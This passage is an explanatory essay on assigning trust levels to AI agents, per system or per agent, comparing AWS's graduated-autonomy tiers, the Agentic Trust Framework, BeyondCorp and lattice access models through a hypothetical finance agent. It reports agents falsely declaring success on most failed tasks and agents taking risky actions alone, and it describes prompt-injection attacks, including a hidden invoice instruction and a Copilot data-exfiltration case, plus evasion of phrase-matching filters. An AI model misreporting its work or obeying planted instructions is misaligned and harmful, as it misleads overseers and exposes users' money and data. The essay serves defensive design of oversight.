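# Per-system and per-agent trust levels for AI agents

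## What a trust level is and what it can be attached to

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools, such as database queries, web requests and calls to a company's internal services. A trust level is a grade that determines which actions the agent may take and how closely people supervise it. The agent's operator, usually the company that runs it, can assign one level that applies everywhere the agent works, or a separate level for each application or data store it uses.

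Companies now face this choice in ordinary operations. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, cite the American bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform, and the payments company Stripe, which, after human review, merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week. They know of no published standard for stating what a deployed agent may do, how independently, and with what safeguards. Banks, vendors and regulators each use their own terms.

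### The finance agent

A hypothetical furniture company runs a finance agent that works on three systems. The agent reads but does not edit the reporting database, which holds copies of the company's invoices, orders and bank balances. It edits the supplier records, which hold suppliers' addresses, contact names and bank account numbers. It can also release payments through the payment service, which moves money out of the company's bank account.

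On an ordinary morning, the agent queries the reporting database for invoices due that week, matches each one to a purchase order and writes a cash forecast for the finance team. It then works through the supplier letters the team has forwarded. One supplier has a new phone number, another has moved its warehouse, and a third wants its money sent to a different bank account. The agent updates the supplier records. In the afternoon, it prepares and releases the week's payments.

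### Systems, credentials and permissions

Here, a system is an application or data store with its own access control. A credential is a key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is calling and what the caller may do. A permission is a rule that allows a stated action on a stated resource, such as reading the invoices table or editing the contact fields of existing suppliers.

An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority to make a particular request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows the requested action. If the finance agent tries to pay a firm that nobody asked it to pay, its token for the payment service is still valid. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a check at every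 tool call instead of broad trust granted once at the start.

The principle of least privilege is the usual standard for how many permissions a program should hold. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles for protecting stored information and says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason it gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also reduces interactions between privileged programs, which makes improper use of a privilege less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The paper adds that designers can use the principle to decide where to put internal barriers, or "firewalls".

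Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated unequal authority with an airline booking system. A reservations clerk might make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding clerk can print a flight's full passenger list. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of any of the eight principles as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design, since none of the principles was an absolute rule.

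Unlike these clerks, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. A dishonest supplier could send the furniture company an invoice containing an instruction, in white type, to replace another supplier's bank details. Such attacks have worked against commercial products. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on agentic systems, including one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, the prompt led it to collect private data and hide the data in a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

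Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, because the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the person it serves. The agent's permissions limit what an attacker can do with that authority.

### Why agents are hard to fit with minimal permissions

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program whose steps are known in advance. A payroll job runs the same queries every month, so an administrator can grant it access to only the tables it uses. Similarly, Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the developer of an Android app chooses permissions from a fixed list and shows them to the user at installation, and that an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them.

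An agent has no such code to inspect. It receives a request in ordinary language and works out the steps itself, which may differ from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Nobody could write the minimal policy for this task before the user stated it. The policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would deny it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session.

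When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the minimal policy changes. By now the agent has read text that outsiders may have written, so an attacker could influence a policy derived from the agent's working context. Clearing the context first would be secure, but it would discard what the agent has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this problem open. They find that existing tools can enforce fine-grained rules where an agent's tools have clear definitions, but somebody still has to specify the rules.

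Operators tend to give an agent enough access for the widest task they can imagine. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has access to all of its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes how agents end up with too much access. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first use looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants write access more broadly than it intended, and rarely revisits the decision.

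Credentials make the problem worse. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points to service accounts, the logins companies create for software, which often have long-lived keys and broad permissions. These suited a nightly batch job, but an agent may need access for only a few minutes. A key that stays valid after the work ends remains in memory or log files, where an intruder can reuse it.

### What a trust level is

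The operator cannot foresee the minimal permissions for every request, so it is tempting to use trust levels instead. The operator defines a short ordered scale and decides once what each level means. Each level *ℓ* stands for a pair (*P*, *M*), where *P* is a set of permissions and *M* is a rule for supervision, such as "a person approves every write" or "a person reads the log on Fridays". On a strictly ordered scale, moving up never removes a permission or tightens supervision.

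A per-agent level is a function *L*(*a*) that depends only on the agent *a*, so it stays the same whatever the agent is working on. A per-system level is a function *L*(*a*, *s*) that depends on both the agent and the system *s*, and its permissions apply only on that system.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a scheme in which agents get more access and less supervision as their trust level rises. At the "Supervised" tier, the agent gains write operations, and a person approves the high-risk ones. At the "Autonomous" tier, the agent has full access, and people only audit its actions afterwards.

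Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with a trust level.

A permission is a single rule that a system enforces, and a trust level determines which of these rules an agent gets. Two agents with different trust levels can hold the same permission. For example, both can release payments, but one can do so alone while the other needs a person's approval.

A sensitivity rating describes the system or its data and would be the same if the company had no agents. Salary figures, for example, are confidential whoever reads them. The record Hsu and colleagues propose for each deployed agent has separate entries for how independently the agent works and for the sensitivity of the data it may access.

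A trust level is a decision that may draw on measured success rates. Suppose the finance agent has matched 990 of its last 1,000 invoices to the right order. Its operator might raise its trust level because of that record, or might look at the ten failures and leave the level unchanged. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) links success rates to autonomy with a design rule that requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. Hsu and colleagues give no reliability profile to an agent that fails even one required safety condition, however well it performs overall.

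The degree of autonomy comes closest to a trust level, because it makes up the supervision half of one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels follow the user's role, from an operator who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who only watches. The paper treats the choice of level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, but most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and metrics.

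The supervision an agent actually gets can also differ from what is formally required. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent counts as working with human approval only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent moves to the next tier of autonomy, whatever its settings are.

How much an agent can access and how closely people supervise it can vary independently. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching, and another that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use a grid with five levels for what a system can perceive and affect and five for how much it acts without people. One corner holds a monitor that continuously scans new legislation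 but cannot alter official records, while a human supervisor reads its briefings and watches for exceptions. Another holds a powerful tool that updates records or sends formal notices, but only when a person explicitly commands it.

A scale on which access widens as supervision loosens has no level for two arrangements the finance agent's operator might choose. The operator might give the agent wide read access under close supervision, letting it read every table in the reporting database, including salaries, on condition that a member of staff checks each report before anyone else receives it. The operator might also give it narrow write access with no supervision, letting it correct only suppliers' phone numbers, without review.

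### What an operator can attach a level to

The simplest unit to attach a trust level to is the agent as a whole, though "agent" needs a definition. Hsu and colleagues attach their profiles to a deployment, by which they mean a particular model version with its tools, credentials, settings and operating environment. They treat a product running in a test environment with read-only credentials as a different risk object from the same product with credentials for live systems. An operator who sets a per-agent level for the first should not automatically apply it to the second.

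The next unit is the agent on one system. The finance agent would then have three levels, which its operator might fill in like this:

| System | What the agent may do | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting database | Read all tables except salaries | Staff review the log once a month |
| Supplier records | Edit existing records | Staff check a sample of edits each day |
| Payment service | Prepare and release payments | A person approves each payment before release |

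Operators can also set trust for units smaller than an agent. They can grade kinds of action: *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) uses a separate trust setting for each of an agent's skills. They can also issue permissions for a single task and withdraw them when the task ends, as Microsoft recommends for work that needs more than an agent's baseline access.

### The case for per-system levels

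The argument that operators should set a level for each system rests on six premises.

1. One level cannot express what operators need. The furniture company wants its agent to read invoices freely and to pay them only with approval. With a single level, the argument goes, it must either restrict the agent on the reporting database or trust it too far on the payment service.

2. A good record on one system is weak evidence about another. Six months of accurate cash forecasts would give the company little reason to expect accurate edits to supplier records, and less to expect sound payments.

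3. Errors cost far more on some systems than on others. The finance team can correct a wrong total in a forecast by running the query again. It may never recover a payment to the wrong account.

4. The system is a workable unit. Each system already has its own access control and credentials, so the operator has somewhere to enforce the level. The premise also requires that the actions available inside one system be similar enough for one level to suit them all.

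5. Levels that are safe separately are safe together. If the company is right to let an agent edit suppliers' bank details, and right to let an agent release payments, then it is also right to let the same agent do both.

6. The gain exceeds the administrative cost. A company with 20 agents and 30 systems would maintain 20 levels under the per-agent design and as many as 600 under the per-system design, if every agent used every system. Staff have to set each one, review it and withdraw it when the work changes. Saltzer and Schroeder put the opposing consideration on the same list as least privilege: designers should keep a protection mechanism as simple and small as possible.

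The argument for separate trust levels depends on some premises more than others. Even if an agent's good record on one system did carry over to another, separate levels could still be justified because errors do more harm in some systems than in others. Weak carry-over could also justify them, even if errors did about the same harm everywhere. If a system turned out to be too coarse a unit, the operator would need finer permissions, and a single level for the whole agent would be even less suitable. If combinations of permissions caused trouble, the operator would keep the separate levels but also have to check them together. The work of maintaining the levels is a more serious objection, because a company that cannot keep 600 settings up to date may be safer with 20 that it can.

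## How schemes with one level for each agent work

The case for separate levels begins with the premise that a single level cannot meet operators' needs. Several organisations have published schemes that give each agent or device a single level. These schemes differ in how an agent earns its level and in what else an operator can set alongside it, and both differences affect how far the premise holds.

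### AWS's graduated autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* says that most teams give an agent either full access or read-only access. Full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access leaves most of an agent's value unused. AWS proposes that an agent start with very little access and earn more through its track record.

The scheme keeps one score for each agent, from 0 to 100, computed over the agent's last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five dimensions:

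- Accuracy (25%) is the share of tasks that came out as expected.
- Safety (20%) covers whether the agent stays within its boundaries and uses only permitted tools.
- Consistency (20%) falls when the agent's use of tools drifts from its usual pattern.
- Compliance (20%) covers the quality of the agent's reasoning before it acts, and whether it keeps to its guardrails.
- Efficiency (15%) falls with needless retries and wasted resources.

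The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | none (all agents start here) | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify; people review anomalies |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything; people audit afterwards |

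A new agent starts at T1 however well it did in testing. It moves up a tier when its score rises more than five points above the bottom of the next tier's range and stays there for 50 actions. It moves down when its score falls below the bottom of its current tier's range. The five-point gap keeps an agent near a boundary from flipping back and forth between tiers.

The agent moves down immediately, whatever its other scores are, if its safety score drops below a separate floor or the software detects a prompt injection. AWS gives no figure for the floor.

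A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the agent's tier on every tool call. Its rules are written in Cedar, a language for access policies, in which a rule that forbids an action overrides all rules that permit it. At T1, a rule forbids every write, execute and delete action. Promotion removes this rule, and demotion restores it. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools off the list shown to the agent, on the reasoning that an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. Because the gateway runs outside the agent's process, enforcement does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

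When agents delegate work to each other, AWS runs the action at the lowest tier in the chain. If agent *a*₁ asks *a*₂, which asks *a*₃, the action runs at min(*L*(*a*₁), *L*(*a*₂), *L*(*a*₃)). Without this rule, a T1 agent could get a payment made by asking a T4 agent to make it. But when each agent has one level for all its actions, the rule can also block legitimate work. If a T4 finance agent passes a payment through a new agent that only formats remittance slips, the payment runs at T1 and the gateway blocks it.

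The ladder also promotes agents based on work that differs from what they will do at the next level. An agent at T1 can only read and list, so its score comes entirely from reading. When it reaches T2 and gains write access, it has no record of writing. AWS partly addresses this by having a person approve high-risk actions at T2.

### Two wrong payments in fifty actions

In this example, the furniture company's finance agent is at T3. Of its last 50 actions, 48 were correct queries to the reporting database and two were payments, both to the wrong supplier. Its accuracy score is 96, because 48 of the 50 actions were correct. It scores 97 on each of the other dimensions.

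| Dimension | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 96 | 24.00 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 97 | 19.40 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 97 | 19.40 |
| Compliance | 0.20 | 97 | 19.40 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | 97 | 14.55 |
| Composite | | | 96.75 |

Every payment the agent has made was wrong, but it is close to entering T4, which requires a score of 96. If its score stays above that mark for a full window, it gains full access and people review its actions only afterwards, so it loses the earlier review that might have caught the next wrong payment.

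This holds for a range of error counts. With the other dimensions still at 97, three wrong payments in 50 actions give a composite score of 96.25, and a fourth brings it below 96. After promotion the margin is much wider, because the agent keeps its tier until the score falls to the bottom of the range. Thirteen wrong payments in 50 actions would leave the composite at 91.25, although so many errors would probably lower some of the other dimensions too.

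Errors also leave the window quickly. If the agent runs 50 queries the next morning, the two payments drop out of the window, accuracy returns to 100 and the composite rises to 97.75. AWS stores a history for each agent, so an auditor could still find the payments, but they no longer affect the tier.

The design has other checks that might catch the payments or block the promotion. The most prominent is the safety floor, but it may not help here because a payment to the wrong supplier, made with a permitted tool, crosses no boundary that the safety score measures. The floor would matter more if a prompt injection had caused the payments. The software compares incoming text with known injection phrases, and a single match blocks the action and reduces trust in the agent. An attacker could avoid the known phrases, and AWS describes these checks as first-pass filters.

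A check on confidence is more likely to keep the agent at T3. The software compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy, and penalises an overconfident failure at twice the normal rate. The composite score is only 0.75 points above the threshold, so a further fall of just over 3 points in accuracy, or just under 4 in safety, would be enough to keep the agent at T3.

The software also compares each call with the agent's usual pattern of tool use. Two payments among 48 queries are unusual, so a reviewer might see them. But the check flags calls because they are rare, so it would be just as likely to flag two correct payments.

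If a reviewer rejects a payment, the money stays in the account and the rejection affects the score. AWS caps the safety score based on how often operators reject proposed actions. A 30 percent rejection rate, for example, caps it at 70. The effect on the finance agent depends on whether the operator calculates the rate over all actions or only payments. Two rejections out of 50 actions give a rate of 4 percent, which caps safety at 96 and leaves the composite at 96.55, still high enough for promotion. If the operator counts only the two payments, the same rejections give a rate of 100 percent and reduce safety to zero.

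AWS also mixes a small number of planted test cases into live traffic to check whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order. These tests would catch a payment made when none was expected, but they would miss a payment to the wrong account, because the agent would still have called the right tool at the right moment.

The most direct protection is a rule at the gateway, which can examine the contents of each call. The operator could forbid agents at every tier from making payments above a set amount or to accounts not on an approved list. That rule would be a permission for one system, added by hand to a scheme that otherwise gives each agent a single level across all systems.

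The operator could instead keep a separate score for the payment service, where the agent's accuracy would be zero. But if two in every 50 actions are payments, the agent would need 1,250 actions to complete a window of 50 payments. After the first 50 actions, the operator would have a small sample of two payments to judge it by.

The example shows that such promotions are possible under the scheme's arithmetic, but not how often they happen. AWS reports no results from companies using the design, and it offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template for one agent.

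Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for groups of agents that work together, also averages five dimensions into one score, from 0 to 1,000. The quality of an agent's output counts for 20 percent, less than accuracy does at AWS, while policy compliance and security count for 25 percent each. A new agent starts at 500, the middle of the scale, whereas AWS starts it at the bottom. Each agent also holds grants that name an action and a resource, and before two agents cooperate, one can require the other to have a minimum score and particular grants.

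### The Agentic Trust Framework

An operator can also base promotion on time served and human sign-off. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), an open specification by the security specialist Josh Woodruff, has four levels named after jobs. An Intern reads data and writes reports but cannot change anything. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out only after a person approves. A Senior carries out approved types of action alone and tells people afterwards. A Principal works autonomously and refers only unusual cases to people.

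To be promoted, an agent has to pass five gates, which cover performance, security, business value, incidents and approval. The requirements rise with each level.

| Requirement | To Junior | To Senior | To Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the level below | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | none | over 95% | over 99% |
| Availability | over 99% | over 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Security checks | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Also penetration testing | Also adversarial testing |
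| Approval | Technical owner, business owner | Also security team | Also risk committee |

Every promotion also requires evidence that the agent is useful and a period without critical incidents. An agent therefore needs at least 14 weeks to go from Intern to Principal. Any significant incident at the top level triggers automatic demotion.

The gates add human judgement that a running score lacks. A risk committee that read the finance agent's log would presumably notice two wrong payments. Two of the gates still look weak for an agent that handles money. A Junior becomes eligible for promotion when people accept more than 95 percent of its recommendations, but a reviewer who approves everything by reflex would also meet that threshold, and the framework lists approval fatigue as a main risk at that level. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, becomes compulsory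 only for a Principal, although a Senior may already act without approval and is just as exposed to a hidden instruction in a supplier's letter. AWS tests against such attacks whenever the operator changes the agent's prompt, settings or tools, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the new version.

Practical evidence for the framework is limited. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team that moved an agent from Intern to Junior and found that people approved more than 95 percent of its recommendations without changes. The account has no comparison group and ends before the agent was allowed to act alone.

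Whether a level in this framework applies everywhere or only in one area of work affects the first premise. The description of a Principal suggests the narrower reading, because the agent is autonomous "within an approved domain". The descriptions of the other three levels have no such phrase. They mention authorised data sources and approved types of action, which restrict what an agent can reach without changing its level. The gates also promote the agent as a whole. No passage gives one agent different levels in two domains, or states what level a Principal has outside its approved domain.

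A domain is unlikely to mean a single system, because one example of a Principal's work is responding to security incidents, which could involve a company's email, login service and laptops. The most natural reading is that the level belongs to the agent and a separate list determines where the agent may use it.

The framework requires every agent to have an explicit list of permitted resources and another of permitted actions, along with limits on how many operations it can perform and how much effect one action can have. The finance agent could be a Senior with a cap on each payment, like the agent in one of the framework's examples that refunds customers within limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which the alliance released for open review in June to fit the framework into its wider governance model, keeps the four levels.

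### Minimum levels in BeyondCorp

Google developed another way to get varied access from a single level for laptops and phones. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company stopped treating a device's presence on the office network as a reason to trust it. Google instead gives each device one trust tier and each resource, such as an application, a database or a part of the network, a minimum tier. A device can use a resource only if its tier is at least as high as the resource's minimum.

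Software works out the tier from dozens of facts about the device, such as whether its disk is encrypted and whether it has the latest security updates. A laptop that lacks some minor updates may drop to a middle tier and lose access to some business applications. One with a virus may be able to reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen one can reach nothing. Osborn and colleagues illustrate minimum tiers with a catering company, whose delivery crew needs only a low tier to look up the address of a wedding and doesn't need the billing system.

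For agents, the rule is that agent *a* may use system *s* if *L*(*a*) ≥ *m*(*s*), where *m*(*s*) is the system's minimum level. The furniture company might set the minimum at 1 for the reporting database, 2 for supplier records and 3 for the payment service. A finance agent at level 2 could read every report and edit supplier records, but could not use the payment service. Contrary to premise 1, the company can keep the agent away from the bank account without restricting its use of the database.

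A system can have more than one minimum level. Janosko and La Prairie (2017) explain in *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces* that a Google service may have different minimums for its components, or for reading and writing. The furniture company could require level 4 to release payments alone, but let an agent at level 2 read invoices freely, prepare payments, and release them with a person's approval. According to premise 1, this arrangement is impossible.

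At AWS, supervision loosens as access grows, but Google's BeyondCorp sets stricter conditions for devices that can reach more sensitive data. Their credentials expire sooner, their users have to prove more often that they are present, and they may have only a few business days to install an update. Google therefore aims to give each device the lowest tier that its work requires, which also means fewer interruptions for the user. A company could treat agents the same way and supervise those at higher levels more closely.

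A single tier makes sense for a laptop because encryption and security updates matter whichever application the user opens. The case for giving an agent a single tier is weaker, because its skill at writing forecasts may have little to do with its skill at paying suppliers.

### How many arrangements one level can express

If each system sets a minimum level for access, an agent with a single level can have different access on different systems. Whether this scheme can suit several agents at once is a harder question.

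Take a scale with *k* levels and a company with *n* systems, each with a fixed minimum. An agent at level ℓ can use every system whose minimum is ℓ or lower. Call this set of systems its access profile, *A*(ℓ). If a system is open to an agent at level 2, it is also open to one at level 3, because a minimum that does not exceed 2 cannot exceed 3. Each profile therefore contains the one below it:

*A*(1) ⊆ *A*(2) ⊆ … ⊆ *A*(*k*)

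The company can assign at most *k* profiles. Splitting each system into reading and writing makes the profiles more detailed but does not add to their number, because agents still differ only in level. The same limit applies if systems offer degrees of access or supervision, provided that no system gives agents at a higher level less access or closer supervision than agents at a lower one.

With separate levels, the operator chooses one of *k* levels independently for each of the *n* systems, which allows up to *kⁿ* profiles. Four levels and five systems give 4⁵ = 1,024 profiles, compared with 4 if the agent has a single level. The number of distinct profiles may be lower, because two levels can have the same effect on a particular system. For example, a level that adds write access makes little difference on a reporting database that nobody can edit.

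The gap between 4 levels and 1,024 possible profiles overstates the practical difference. A company with 20 agents needs at most 20 profiles, and quite possibly fewer. Four levels are enough if the agents' access needs nest, so that each agent needs everything the agent below it needs and perhaps more. They fail if two agents each need something the other should not have.

Suppose the furniture company adds two agents with narrow jobs. A payroll agent reads the salary tables and must not release payments. A payment agent releases payments and must not read salaries. The company needs a level for each agent and a minimum for each resource such that all four of these conditions hold:

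- *L*(payroll agent) ≥ *m*(salaries)
- *L*(payroll agent) < *m*(payments)
- *L*(payment agent) ≥ *m*(payments)
- *L*(payment agent) < *m*(salaries)

The first two conditions require the minimum level for salaries to be lower than the minimum for payments, and the last two require the opposite. No choice of numbers satisfies both requirements, even on a scale with a hundred levels, so at least one agent will lack access it needs or have access it should not have.

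Premise 1 therefore holds for some groups of agents but not for a single agent. The furniture company could assign its original finance agent one level with suitable minimums. Once it has a payroll agent and a payment agent, levels alone are not enough.

### Clearances with compartments

Military security faced the same difficulty with people. Two officers with top secret clearance may work on different projects and have no reason to read each other's files. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a mathematical model of security for shared computers, therefore gives every running program and every file both a classification from an ordered scale and a set of need-to-know categories, which might be project numbers. Under this model, a program's access to a file is a compromise if the program lacks either the appropriate clearance or the need to know.

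*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the rule for comparing such labels. One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Top secret with category A dominates secret with category A, but it is incomparable with secret with category B because neither dominates the other. Any two labels on a single scale can be compared, which is why a single scale could not accommodate the payroll agent and the payment agent. With categories, the company can put both agents at the same level and keep each out of the other's work by giving one the category for salaries and the other the category for payments.

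The Agentic Trust Framework's lists of permitted resources and Microsoft's grants serve much the same purpose. Both schemes use these controls alongside a level, so an operator who adopts either one already has a way to handle the pair of agents above.

Even with categories, a scheme with one level for each agent cannot give an agent different levels on two systems that it may use. For example, an officer with top secret clearance and categories A and B has top secret clearance on both projects, and cannot be limited to secret on project B. With four levels and five systems, each with its own category, this restriction leaves 4 × 2⁵ = 128 possible labels, compared with the 1,024 combinations that separate levels allow.

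For agents, this matters most when the level decides supervision. Suppose the furniture company lets a supplier agent edit supplier records without approval but wants a person to approve its payments. It lets a treasury agent make payments without approval but wants a person to approve its edits to supplier records. Categories can't distinguish the two agents because both use both systems. If a higher level means less supervision, the supplier agent would need a higher level than the treasury agent for supplier records and a lower one for payments. The company would have to give each agent a separate level for each system, or write approval rules for each agent that don't depend on its level.

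It is not known how often companies have such agents, but military practice gives a rough guide to how many combinations a large organisation uses. Sandhu reproduces a set of labels based on common military practice, with four classifications and eight categories. These allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, but the set has only 21. Apart from the top label, no label combines more than three categories. Most of the categories apply to top secret material, and none appear below secret.

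That pattern suggests that a company could keep a plain level for ordinary systems and add distinctions only where the stakes are high, such as on payments and salaries. But the evidence is a single set of labels that govern who may learn a secret, so it is little help in judging how many distinctions a company needs among agents that edit records and move money.

### The case for one level

A single level is much easier to explain than a profile of several levels. The Agentic Trust Framework names its levels after jobs to encourage people to think of agents as "digital employees" that earn responsibility. With these titles, a business owner who has to approve a promotion can also picture what it means for a Junior to become a Senior without reading the access rules for each system.

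Having one level for each agent also simplifies an audit. AWS keeps one current tier and one dated history for each agent. An auditor who wants to know why the finance agent could release a payment on a given day can look up its tier on that day and then the rules for that tier. With a separate level for each system, the auditor has to find the right history first, and may need three histories if the payment also drew on the reporting database and the supplier records.

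A single level helps most when an operator needs to revoke trust, because some faults affect an agent wherever it works. If a model update makes the finance agent error-prone, or an attacker takes control of it, the operator should distrust it on every system at once. Under Microsoft's AgentMesh specification, an operator who revokes trust in an agent sets its score to zero and keeps its record for later inspection. At Google, a change in a device's state typically reaches the enforcement points in less than a second.

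When an agent's authority is spread over several mechanisms, demoting the agent fully means tightening all of them. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's toolkit for governing agents with the Agentic Trust Framework. The toolkit can demote an agent through its execution rings, which separate levels of privilege, or through its trust tiers, and it restricts capabilities separately. The assessment reports that the toolkit had no single controller to coordinate these steps. Microsoft describes the document as an internal self-assessment, so the reported gap is more credible than the claim to have addressed all 25 requirements.

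An operator can keep separate levels and still revoke an agent's access quickly by adding a global ceiling, *G*(*a*), on the agent's level on all systems. The agent's effective level on system *s* is then min(*G*(*a*), *L*(*a*, *s*)). If the bottom level allows nothing, lowering the ceiling to the bottom stops the agent everywhere and leaves the individual levels in place for when the operator restores it. AWS's emergency stop works along these lines. It adds one rule that denies every tool call, whatever the agent's tier, and typically takes effect within seconds. The need to stop an agent quickly is therefore an argument for some global control.

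The advantages in explanation and audit are harder to reproduce, but a single level can lose them too. Google found some services difficult to move behind the gateways that enforce its access rules and had to allow exceptions for them, each with a named owner and an expiry date. Osborn and colleagues report that as the exceptions accumulated, it became less obvious to users why the system had denied them access. Google trained its support staff to explain denials and built a tool that traces the events behind a device's tier. An operator who keeps one level for agents whose needs conflict will also have to write exceptions, and each exception makes it harder to tell from the level what an agent may do.

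## Whether a good record on one system says anything about another

Minimum levels and categories determine what a trust level can express. The operator must still decide when an agent has earned a given level, and most published schemes base this decision on the agent's record. According to premise 2, that record counts for little outside the system where the agent built it.

### Six payments and 600 queries

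Suppose the furniture company's finance agent runs 600 report queries and makes six payments in its first week without an error. An agent with failure rate *p* gets *n* independent actions right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which *n* correct actions in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

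| Work | Clean actions | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Report queries | 600 | 0.50% |
| Payments | 6 | 39.3% |
| Both pooled | 606 | 0.49% |

The queries are good evidence that the agent rarely gets one wrong. The six payments are weak evidence of anything, because an agent that got one in three wrong would still have about a 9 percent chance of getting all six right.

The pooled figure correctly bounds the average failure rate over that week's mix of work, but payments make up only 1 percent of that mix, so the average can be low even if the agent often fails on payments. If the agent failed on 39 percent of payments and 0.1 percent of queries, the average would be 0.49 percent, just inside the bound. AWS's composite score pools records in this way.

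Even the separate bounds can be too optimistic. They treat actions as independent, but six payments to the same familiar supplier are closer to one observation than to six. They also assume that somebody notices every failure, and an operator can't rely on the agent to report its own failures. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested agents on simulated business applications for the automation company Zapier. Opus 4.7 declared success in 72 percent of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91 percent. A record is only useful if a person or other software checks what happened in the system.

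### A separate record for each kind of task

An operator can keep a separate record for each kind of work an agent does. In *Earned Autonomy*, the game developer Ken Schachter describes a system that does this for his own agents, with categories such as expense reports and emails to publishers.

Each record is a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Its two parameters, α and β, are roughly counts of successes and failures. A new record starts at Beta(1, 1), where every success rate is equally likely. When the user approves a proposed action, α rises by 1. When the user rejects one, β rises by 2, because Schachter thinks a wrong action taken without asking is much worse than an unnecessary request for approval. An approval adds less to α if the user edited the draft first, for example 0.3 if they rewrote 16 to 40 percent of the text.

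Two quantities follow from the record:

- Trust is the expected success rate, α / (α + β).
- Uncertainty is 2 / (α + β), which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

To act alone, an agent needs trust of at least 0.85 and uncertainty of at most 0.15 in that category.

After six approved payments, the finance agent's payment record is Beta(7, 1). Its trust is 7/8 = 0.875, which is high enough, but its uncertainty is 2/8 = 0.25, so a person still approves each payment. The seventh payment the agent proposes is to the wrong supplier, and the reviewer rejects it. The record becomes Beta(7, 3), trust falls to 0.70 and uncertainty falls to 0.20. The agent now needs ten approvals in a row to reach Beta(17, 3), where trust is exactly 0.85. Its record on report queries remains at Beta(601, 1).

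With one pooled record, the agent would have been at Beta(607, 1) before the rejection and Beta(607, 3) after it. Its trust would have fallen from 0.998 to 0.995, and it would have qualified to make payments on its own the whole time.

Schachter started with a single trust score for each agent. He reports that agents trusted for routine tasks went on to take new and risky actions alone, and he calls separate categories "non-negotiable". This is one developer's account of his own system, and it doesn't include a measured comparison of the two designs.

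An operator who keeps separate records must also decide how much evidence is enough. Under Schachter's thresholds, an agent can act alone after 12 clean payments, although the upper bound on its failure rate is still 22 percent. A second check, which multiplies the stakes of an action by the agent's distrust and uncertainty scores, might still send a large payment for approval. An unrelated project also called *Earned Autonomy* lets an agent issue refunds with full autonomy after a 95 percent pass rate over at least 12 samples, once a person approves the promotion. An agent with exactly 12 samples must pass them all to qualify, which gives the same 22 percent bound. The furniture company would need 59 clean payments to bring the bound below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent.

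### The same model in different business domains

Small samples are a reason to keep separate records until the evidence builds up. If premise 2 is correct, an agent's true success rates also differ between systems. Benchmarks that score the same model in several business domains provide some evidence on this.

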